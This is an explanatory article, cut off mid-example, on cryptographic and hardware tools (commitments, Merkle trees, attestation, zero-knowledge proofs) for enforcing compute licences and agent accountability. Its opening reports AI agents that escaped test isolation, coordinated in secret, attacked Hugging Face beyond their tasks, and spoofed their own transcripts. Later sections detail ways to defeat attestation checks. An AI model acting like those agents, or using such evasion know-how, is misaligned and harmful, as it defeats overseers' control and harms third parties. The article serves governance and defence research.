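# Privacy-preserving cryptography for enforcing rules on AI compute and AI agents

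## The rules to be enforced and the cryptography they would rest on

Privacy-preserving verification uses techniques from cryptography and hardware security to let one party, the prover, show another, the verifier, that it has followed a rule without handing over the data an inspector would ordinarily read. Some of these techniques, such as digital signatures, are already used across most of the internet, while others have barely been used outside research. Researchers in AI governance now propose them for two kinds of rules: rules on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and rules on AI agents, programs that take a goal, break it into steps and carry them out with tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account.

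### From a break-in to two rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises and meant each to run in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

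An attacking program does not identify its operator. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports an account given at a Congressional Internet Caucus event that OpenAI identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face as its own only after Hugging Face had repelled them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's office citing this incident and others like it to justify the bill. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Under a bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, the people who build agents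 and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

Rules on compute are one way to constrain misbehaving agents, because an agent has to run on somebody's chips, and a copy that escapes has to run on somebody else's. Whoever controls the chips can therefore apply a rule there. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for regulating at this level. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of power. Export controls and licences can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and operations, unlike ideas, can be counted. One proposal Ansari surveys is a "pause button" for the world's compute, which would combine caps on operations, licences that chips check offline, and registries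 of chips.

Two sample rules represent this class of proposals. Under the licence rule, a training run must stay below the number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that training consists of) written on its licence. Under the agent rule, an AI agent that rents servers must answer to a known legal person, meaning a human or company that a court can hold liable.

Neither rule would obviously have prevented the July attack. OpenAI would presumably have held a licence, and METR's account describes agents escaping from OpenAI's own tests, with no sign that they first had to rent machines under a false name. The argument for the rules concerns cases that go further, such as a developer who trains a powerful model without telling anyone, or an agent that copies itself to rented servers and pays from an untraceable account. Even in those cases, an agent that has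 escaped its controls will not volunteer its owner's name, so the agent rule works only where the companies that rent out servers turn away agents that cannot show a credential.

### What the law already counts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered operators of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which puts it well above the EU threshold but well below the US one. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*,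 by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites these training figures from Meta's own report.

Both thresholds trigger duties but forbid nothing, so the licence rule is stricter than either law. Both laws also relied on developers to report their own figures. Ansari finds that neither jurisdiction has set up an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. A developer could also keep its reported figures under the threshold by splitting a run across reporting boundaries, or by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. US law places no broad duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*.

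Self-reporting has one real merit, which is that the authority sees very little. The trouble begins when the authority wants to check.

### What ordinary enforcement would expose

The conventional way to check a declared training run is for an inspector to read the logs and the code, and perhaps re-run parts of the computation. Re-running requires the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In a shared data centre, the inspector also has to look at other jobs, because the only direct way to establish that a job was not secretly part of the same run is to find out what it was. Some of those jobs belong to other customers, and some serve finished models to the public, which means the machine's memory holds people's prompts and any private details in them.

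A milder form of inspection uses the records cloud companies already keep for billing. Ansari lists chip-hours, types of chip, network layout, power draw and network traffic, and describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. This is sensible for customers who are not trying to hide their work. Software that guesses from such signals whether a job is AI training has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. A regulator who wants more certainty therefore ends up asking to see more of the customer's data or code, which again conflicts with privacy.

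Enforcing the agent rule would mostly expose information about people. Banks perform know-your-customer checks, which cover a customer's identity, real owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Executive Order 14110 would have extended these checks to foreign customers of American cloud companies. If they were applied to agents, they would create a record under the owner's name each time an agent rented a machine. If a person's agents handled travel, research and correspondence, a few server companies would hold a fairly complete record of that person's activities, and any authority entitled to request it could obtain it.

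In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) counts the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst ways such governance could fail. She also doubts that one has to choose between governance and privacy. Preventing misuse might not require anyone to read conversations if the machine could prove that every request had passed through the required filters and access controls. She gives a mixed answer on whether current technology can support such proofs.

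### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into parts. For the two sample rules, these parts reduce to three needs.

The declaration has to be accurate. If a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP that produced a certain model, the verifier needs evidence that this run really did produce that model and really did take that many operations. The declared activity also has to adhere to the rule. Here that is a comparison of two numbers, though for other rules, such as a ban on models that help with weapons, it is a hard scientific problem in itself. And the declarations have to be complete: no relevant computation may have taken place outside them. (Cryptographers also use the word completeness for a property of proof systems. In what follows it has only the meaning given here.)

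Completeness is difficult to prove because it is a claim that something does not exist. Baker and colleagues split it further into accounting for all the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden centres. For known centres, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the operator proves what each job was and shows that the jobs together use all of the building's capacity, leaving none for a secret job. No comparable calculation exists for hidden centres.

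The agent rule has the same structure. The credential an agent presents must be genuine and belong to that agent, a real and accountable person must be behind the agent, and no agent may rent servers without a credential. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusing a check as itself a violation, even though the party has not been caught breaking the rule, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already presumes the worst when a party refuses.

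### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

Nearly every tool in this field rests on a few basic constructions, which can all be illustrated with one small example. A firm has a licence for 10^25 FLOP and carries out a four-week training run. Each week it records the compute it used: 2.1, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.0 × 10^24. The firm would rather not publish the weekly figures, because a competitor could use them to work out when it added chips or when something broke.

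A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

Working backwards does become easy if the file is guessable. Were the firm to publish the bare hash of "2.3 × 10^24", anyone could hash every plausible figure and see which one matched. So the firm picks a long random number r, joins it to the figure x, and publishes

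c = H(r ∥ x)

where H is the hash function and ∥ means "joined end to end". This is a commitment. Later the firm can open it by disclosing r and x, and the verifier hashes them again and compares. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, name the two properties that matter. A commitment is hiding, in that it reveals nothing about the figure inside, and binding, in that the firm cannot later open it to a different figure.

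Four weeks need only four commitments, but the log of a real training run may have millions of entries. A Merkle tree boils them down to one. The firm first hashes each entry together with its position and its own random number:

h₁ = H(1 ∥ r₁ ∥ x₁), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

It then hashes the results in pairs, and the pairs together:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄)
root = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄)

The firm publishes only the root. If the verifier asks about week 3, the firm hands over x₃, r₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ from x₃ and r₃, then h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, then a root from h₁₂ and h₃₄, and compares that root with the published one. If the two match, the verifier knows that 2.3 × 10^24 was the third entry when the root was published, and has learned nothing about the other weeks. The position number stops the firm from presenting one week's entry as another's; *OVIG* (2026), a protocol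 for checking AI training, numbers its entries in the same way. This check needed two neighbouring hashes. A million entries would need twenty, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes left to combine.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same technique at full scale. In their design, the developer publishes a single hash before training starts, covering a description of the model's architecture and the Merkle roots of the training data and of the initial weights. An auditor can later ask about one batch of data or one layer of the model without seeing the rest.

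The firm uses a digital signature to tie the root to itself and to a date. It holds a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the root, the date and the licence number. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing one requires the private key. Even an attacker who has collected many signed messages should be unable to sign a new one. The firm therefore cannot disown the root afterwards, and an outsider cannot pass off another root as the firm's. Two tools described later also rely on signatures: remote attestation is in essence a chip's signature on the hash of the software it loaded, and a credential is an issuer's signature on facts about its holder.

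These techniques are mature and take little compute, but they cannot show that the firm's records are accurate or complete. If the chips performed 5.3 × 10^24 operations in week 3 and the firm recorded 2.3 × 10^24, every check would still succeed. The firm could also leave a fifth week out of the tree. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise the same worry about their own design, that without an independent witness a developer could fabricate consistent commitments for computations that never happened. They propose a device on the network cables that records traffic between the machines. A smaller gap in the example is that opening week 3 does not reveal the total. The firm could open all four entries and give up its privacy, or it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which would show only that the hidden figures add up to less than 10^25.

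### Who might be cheating

How much those gaps matter depends on the prover. A careless company keeps poor records and files late, but it doesn't forge anything. Signed commitments help a lot with such a company, because they commit it to its figures soon after they are recorded and make later changes visible. But an honest company can still sign a record that its own software has falsified. In the July incident, the agents extensively researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts, and METR found successful spoofing, all of it small-scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

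A dishonest operator, who has administrator rights and physical access to the machines, is harder to deal with. Such an operator can run one program and report another, or split a large run across several cloud companies so that each sees only a harmless piece. Counters on the chip are of limited help. Nvidia's H100 has some that track operations, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest metering option against an adversary because firmware can access them. The evidence has to come from something the operator cannot alter, which in practice means a key locked inside the hardware.

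A state that owns the data centre can hide a second one and employ laboratories to take chips apart. It may also be able to order a chip maker under its jurisdiction to build in a flaw or hand over the signing keys. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) take well-resourced states as their main opponent and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against them. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of any check built into the chip, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle. Chinese officials have as much reason to doubt a key issued by an American company as American officials have to doubt a Chinese data centre.

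Baker and colleagues respond by using several independent layers, so that a state would have to defeat the chip, the devices attached to it and the people who work there, any of whom might talk. Ansari proposes a lower standard, under which governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras do, but need not make it impossible. That standard seems reasonable for a box or a cable, but it fits a signing key less well, because someone who has quietly copied the key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's own.

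## How a machine proves which software it is running

Whoever administers a computer can make its software give a false report of what is running. In remote attestation, the processor makes the report instead. It signs a statement of which software it has loaded, using a key that the administrator cannot read. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, published the general design in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues.

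Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means running work inside a TEE, so that the operator cannot read the data even while the processor is using it.

### From a fused key to a signed report

The process begins in the factory, where the chip maker burns a different secret into each processor's fuses. Dedicated circuits can use this secret, but ordinary software cannot read it. The maker also certifies the chip's public key so that anyone can check whether a signature came from genuine hardware. In practice, vendors derive several keys from the fused secret.

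A computer starts in stages. A small program in permanent memory starts the firmware, the firmware starts a bootloader, and the bootloader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, which then runs the applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and adds the hash to a protected register:

R_new = H(R_old ∥ m)

Here m is the hash of the component about to start, and R begins at zero. An altered kernel can add entries to the register once it is running, but it cannot remove the entry for its own hash, because the bootloader recorded that hash before starting the kernel and only a restart can reset the register. Starting the same components in a different order also produces a different final value. A verifier who knows the expected hash of each component repeats the calculation and compares the result with the register's final value.

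Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), gives each protected machine five registers, described in *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). The first covers the initial firmware and is fixed before the machine starts. The second covers the firmware's settings, the third covers the kernel and its start-up parameters, and the fourth covers the applications. Intel reserved the fifth.

A report signed on Monday would still have a valid signature on Friday, even if the operator had replaced the software in between. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and accepts only a report that includes it. The nonce proves that the report was signed recently, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements in it may still be old, since the processor may have recorded them at start-up, weeks earlier.

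The program can fill 64 bytes of a TDX report, enough for a hash covering both the nonce and a public key it has just generated inside the TEE. Since the matching private key never leaves the TEE, a user who encrypts a message to that public key knows that only the attested program can read it.

An Intel machine signs in two steps. The processor first produces a report that only the same processor can check. A small Intel program on that machine, the quoting enclave, then checks the report and signs it with an attestation key, producing a "quote" that anyone can verify. One certificate authenticates the attestation key, another authenticates the key that signed the first certificate, and so on up to Intel's root certificate. The verifier already has a copy of this root certificate and has to accept it without proof. It is called the root of trust because every later check depends on it.

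If the chain is sound, the verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects and checks whether the firmware versions have known flaws. Attestation can also control access to encrypted data if the data's owner releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed these checks. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that sends an encrypted machine learning model to customers' devices and withholds the key from each device until it has proved that it is running the right software.

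This kind of control is often missing under the licence rule, because a developer that trains its own model on its own machines already has every key it needs. Attestation can still provide evidence in that case, but the regulator has to impose the consequences for any violation.

### From the processor to the GPUs

Early TEEs protected one application at a time, allowed it little memory, and required developers to write software specially for them. Newer processors protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that divides the server among its virtual machines, can ordinarily read all their memory. TDX encrypts a confidential virtual machine's private memory with a key that never leaves the processor's encryption hardware. The hypervisor can still deny the machine resources or switch it off, but if it tries to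 read the private memory, it gets zeros. If it writes there, the processor detects the change and stops the machine from using the altered data.

That alone would do little for AI, because most of the arithmetic happens on GPUs. These have their own memory and exchange data with the processor over a connection that the operator can tap. Since the H100 generation, NVIDIA has addressed this by giving each GPU its own attestation and encrypting the connection. The company has published only an outline of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out the rest from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's drivers and experiments on an H100.

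The GPU, like the processor, has a secret fused into it. At start-up it combines this secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, so a GPU with different firmware signs with a different key. A program inside the confidential virtual machine then collects a chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a tampered driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked. Next it requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares the records with NVIDIA's published reference values. If they all match, the user can start using the GPU.

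The driver and the GPU meanwhile establish a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the traffic between them. Data leaves the virtual machine encrypted, passes through a buffer that the operator can see, and is decrypted only inside the GPU. The GPU also hides most of its internal state from the operator. When Gu and colleagues read all of the H100's control registers in confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do.

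A remote verifier gets Intel's quote for the virtual machine and NVIDIA's report for the GPU. The measurements in the quote can cover the program that checks the GPU. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, uses this approach. According to Gloria Z, its boot program checks the GPUs first and adds the results to the report that the hardware signs.

Gu and colleagues found some leaks in the connection. The driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping unencrypted, so an attacker could follow the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them. An attacker could also learn something about the size of large transfers from how long they take. These weaknesses are peripheral to the design, and the team reported them to NVIDIA. A bigger limitation of the study is that the team could not establish whether protection was complete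 on the path applications use to send their own work to the GPU, because NVIDIA's closed software handles that path.

### Writing the rule into the program

A hash of a program is useful to a regulator only if the program enforces the rule. So the approach is to build the rule into the program and then attest the program.

The firm with a licence for 10^25 FLOP could understate its compute in its own signed records. Suppose it instead has to train inside confidential virtual machines under an agreed program. The program checks the licence, starts the run, adds up the operations it sends to the GPUs, and halts before the total passes the limit. At the end, it signs the total with a key that exists only inside the TEE. The auditor reads the source code once, works out the hash the finished program should have, and from then on only sends nonces and compares hashes. The training data and weights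 stay with the firm, and the total could too if the program signs only a statement that the run stayed under the limit.

NVIDIA switches off its GPU profiling tools in confidential mode because they could leak protected memory, so the program would have to calculate the number of operations from the work it sends to the GPU.

Gloria Z sketches a similar arrangement for finished models. The attested program passes every prompt through a safety filter and sends anything flagged to a second private system, which decides what to do about it under its own attested rules. The program records the computing resources used for each request and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. It can also require a signature from a separate identity checker before serving anyone, which is roughly what the agent rule needs. The company and the auditor can then both confirm that the identity check takes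 place without linking anyone's identity to their prompts. Gloria Z notes that outsiders could also act as the auditor, using the same method to check that a government is not using AI for surveillance.

An attestation covers only the virtual machine that produced it, so a second, unattested workload on the same machines would go unnoticed. The approach is still attractive within that limit because the auditor examines one program, even if it handles millions of conversations.

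### Private AI services already in use

Several large companies run systems of this kind to persuade customers that the company itself cannot read what they send.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Before a device sends the server the key to a request, it checks the server's attestation and confirms that the measured software appears in a public log that Apple can only add to. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) lists the five requirements Apple set itself. The servers must keep no data after a request, the guarantees must be technically enforceable, no administrator may have privileged access to a running server, an attacker must not be able to single out one user, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software. The log helps with the last two because Apple cannot send one customer's requests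 to a doctored program without leaving a public trace. Apple also publishes the software images and a research environment where outsiders can run them.

Until this year, all of these servers were Apple's own. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the service to Google Cloud. The extension combines Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security hardware, and Apple still decides which software may run. InfoQ (2026) describes the roll-out as a preview that expands through the summer while Apple's own servers continue alongside. This brings the service closer to the situation a regulator would face, where one party makes the promise and another holds the machine. Husain and Nguyen observe that it also requires users to trust hardware and firmware from more companies.

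WhatsApp and Google have services that follow the same pattern, according to Gloria Z, who worked from the companies' published designs. Google announced its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and the security company NCC Group published a review of it that month. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) lists both the announcement and the review.

In all these services, the operator sees encrypted traffic and its timing and volume. The attested program has access to everything, and its code determines what leaves the TEE. In Apple's system for authenticating photographs, for example, the phone sends the complete raw image to Private Cloud Compute, where the program must decrypt it to develop it. According to Husain and Nguyen's summary of Apple's privacy notice, Apple cannot access the raw photograph but does receive sensor identifiers and some of the photo's metadata.

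These services show that ordinary devices can routinely check attestations on commercial hardware without the devices' owners noticing. But the services were not built to satisfy a regulator, and they run finished models (inference), whereas the licence rule concerns training.

### A trial between Anthropic and a government institute

One experiment came closer to an official inspection. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked on it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the problem. A government institute has confidential questions that test a model for dangerous knowledge, and the developer has a confidential model. If the institute hands over the questions, the developer can train on them, and if the developer hands over the model,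 it loses control of it.

Each side set up a server holding its confidential material and a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock versions and submitted it with policies on its permitted inputs and outputs and how it could run. Staff on both sides then read the code, checked the attestation of a confidential machine with an NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud, and signed their approval. The two servers sent the real material to the machine over encrypted channels only after both sides had signed. The machine ran the test, delivered the results and shut down, and the software removed any remaining data.

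Both parties saw the code, the policies, the stand-ins and a log of every action, but not each other's confidential material. In this trial, only the researcher who had started the evaluation received the results. The model's architecture was visible to everyone, which a developer with a secret design would not accept. OpenMined was working on a way to hide the architecture.

The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's confidential model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. It therefore does not show how fast or secure the process would be at the scale of a current model, and is more useful for what it shows about how people handle the process. With everyone on one call, the trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the material, run the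 test and return the results, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They also found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser.

Half an hour is not much time for an occasional evaluation, but it would be a heavy burden if every training job or software update needed a new approval. Rules on compute would need standard programs that an auditor approves once and many companies use.

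### What it costs

Confidential computing would be hard to require if it halved the speed of every chip. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on one Intel server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each job twice, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once in a TDX virtual machine with its GPUs in confidential mode, and kept everything else the same, including the disks and model files. They also restarted the server between runs, because earlier jobs could leave a GPU in a state whose effect on speed could be mistaken for that of encryption. An early run without a restart had shown a 16% slowdown on a job where the actual slowdown was 2%.

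| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | under 1% in most tests |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The inference figures are losses of output, and the training figures are increases in the time each step takes.

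GPUs do arithmetic at practically the same speed in confidential mode as in normal mode, and the losses come from communication. Each command from the processor to a GPU travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. The widely used serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 and cut output by a third. The remedy is to record a long sequence of commands once and send it as a unit. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, the job took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode when the commands were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled. Other unmodified programs lost time because confidential mode made the GPU wait while each result travelled back to the processor, and a software change removed most of that delay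 too.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to deal with. During training, GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and confidential mode encrypts all of them. No software patch removes the resulting performance loss. In inference, the loss occurs mainly while the model reads the prompt, so it is proportionally largest for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens (fragments of words) and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

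Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They assumed that the protection holds without testing it, and they did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. Their paired design is still good, and they report unfavorable figures alongside favorable ones. They mention that NVIDIA reports similarly low overhead for inference, but NVIDIA sells the chips and so has an interest in that result.

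The main gap for the licence rule is that Asad and Grunseid tested only a single server. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, which would fill 2,048 servers of this size. In confidential mode on this system, a GPU can't send data straight to the network card. The data has to go through the processor's memory and the slow encrypted connection, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much that slows a job spread over many servers. A new hardware standard could remove this detour, but the server they tested did not support it. On eight GPUs, a 13% slowdown would add three or four days to a four-week run. For a run large enough to need a licence, the slowdown is unknown and probably larger.

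### What the verifier still has to trust

Anything left out of a hash can change without affecting whether the hash matches. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and, Gloria Z reports, heavily emphasized settings that the measurement did not cover, such as feature flags and the options an operator passes to a program at start-up. If one of those options turns off the safety filter, the attestation stays the same. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

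The launch measurement can also go out of date. An attacker who takes over the kernel after start-up could replace a program without changing the recorded hash. Designers therefore strip the system down to little more than the kernel and one application, with no remote login and no way to install software, and measure more of the configuration. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), for example, uses the Intel-reserved register to record the settings and signing key of the software that issues attestations.

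An auditor reads source code, but the chip measures the compiled program, and compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files with entirely different hashes. A reproducible build avoids this by fixing every tool and library, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same hash. Reproducible builds are still uncommon. A common substitute is to have a trusted outside service compile the program and sign the result, but the verifier must then trust that service too. Husain and Nguyen cite a finding from *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent study of the service's software, that reproducible builds cannot match the source code Apple has published to the programs it ships.

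Someone also has to understand the code, as Husain and Nguyen showed with a small model of Apple's photo service. They wrote two programs that process photographs, one of which also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from a calculation used in training neural networks, and put both on the approved list. Both programs passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs. But from the retained data, Husain and Nguyen could almost perfectly reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph used in that calculation.

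Their test ran on ordinary computers with a simulated hardware key. It is not evidence that Apple retains anything, and because they approved the second program themselves, it doesn't show that such a program would get past a careful reviewer. It does show that a client who checks only whether a program is on the list learns nothing about what the program does. The same check would not reveal that a training program's counter skips every tenth operation. AI companies also regard much of their code as a trade secret. Gloria Z thinks the weights and prompts can stay private without much harm to an audit, but she is unsure whether anyone can judge the software properly after seeing only part of it.

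Code review does not reduce the risk posed by the vendor's signing keys. Anyone who controls the keys that Intel or NVIDIA uses to certify its chips could certify a chip that doesn't exist and sign reports on software that never ran. A company that already buys all its processors from these vendors may not mind, but a foreign government might well object. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues certificates for websites, will provide independent attestation for Google's confidential machines. That reduces the dependence on Google, but the evidence DigiCert examines still relies on keys that the chip makers installed. Using two chip makers doesn't provide a backup either. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, so the system is secure only if both vendors have done their work properly.

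### Whoever holds the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines extracted attestation keys using cheap equipment. Vendors say their protections are not meant to cover such attacks.

Customers of a cloud company can tolerate this exclusion because the company has locked cages, cameras and a reputation to protect. Under the licence rule, however, the firm that the regulator is checking may own the building, and it can spend months alone with the hardware. If it extracted one key, it could sign reports saying that it was running an approved program while it ran a different one. Of the weaknesses described here, this one most undermines attestation as a check on a dishonest operator.

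One defence against physical tampering is to guard the site, by keeping the machines in a data centre that the prover does not control or behind seals and cameras that inspectors check. Attestation then only has to withstand an operator who controls the software, which is much closer to what its designers had in mind than an attacker with tools and plenty of time.

A second reply is to accept only some genuine chips. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that trust only listed devices, or only devices endorsed by a chosen authority, citing physical possession as a reason. A regulator could keep a list of the machines in licensed data centres. Verifiers would then reject a key that someone extracted at home from a second-hand chip, but would still accept a key stolen from a listed machine until somebody noticed the theft. The list therefore depends on physical security at the data centres,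 and on knowing that each listed machine is still in its data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the problem of location by extending attestation to the data centre in which a confidential virtual machine runs.

Neither measure helps against a flaw that the vendor built in. The proposed remedy is open chip design. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware, so anyone can look for mistakes or back doors. Some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open designs. Gloria Z is fairly hopeful about them because components that must be shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as encryption algorithms did. She also mentions circuits that derive a chip's identity from tiny physical differences between chips, which could reduce the need to trust the manufacturer with the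 keys.

An open design does not prove that the factory built the chip as designed, and the supply chain remains hard to inspect. An open root of trust also would not make the rest of the chip open. Most of the circuits and firmware that protect data on NVIDIA's GPUs are still proprietary, which is why Gu and colleagues had to work from patents.

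## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model was run as claimed

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Unlike attestation, the proof doesn't depend on a key that a company put into a chip. In the usual arrangement for AI, a company publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then accompanies a reply with a proof that those weights produced it.

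The obstacle has always been how much computing the prover needs. In November 2026, two groups published working provers for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (weights). In most of their tests, proving a reply still took roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as running the model.

### What makes it a proof

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives three defining properties of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot get a false claim accepted, except with a probability too small to matter. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the prover's secret could fake a record of the exchange that nobody can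 tell from a real one, because a real record then can't be giving the secret away.

### One proof from start to finish

Suppose a company holds weights that a regulator has approved. It first builds a Merkle tree over them and publishes the root, which it has to do only once per model.

Next it writes the model's calculations as equations. A neuron that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results becomes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a large model becomes billions of such equations. Some functions, such as exponentials, make poor equations. For those the company uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used appears in the table. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general form of the result:

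C(x, w) = 0

Here x is the public part, such as the prompt and the reply. The private part w, called the witness, contains the weights and every intermediate value. C collects all the equations, each written as an expression that equals zero when the equation holds.

The equations use a finite field, which is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. A result that reaches p starts again from 0, like the hours on a clock. This arithmetic is exact, but it can make a false result look correct. If p were 7, then 3 × 5 = 15 would count as 1, and a prover could pass off 1 as the product. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), one of the two November provers, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and adds bounds that keep both sides of every equation below it. When Solberg removed one of these bounds as a test, a forged calculation passed.

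The company then runs the model on the prompt, records the intermediate values and commits to them. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model of 32 billion parameters, Solberg's prover commits to about 6 × 10^11 numbers. The verifier can't look at them all, so it has to detect even one false number by asking a few random questions.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a check that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how a few random numbers can test the result. Take two small matrices, with a semicolon marking the start of a new row:

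A = [1 2; 3 4]
B = [5 6; 7 8]

The prover claims that their product is C = [19 22; 43 50]. Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 5), and computes:

B·r = (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54)
A·(B·r) = (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336)
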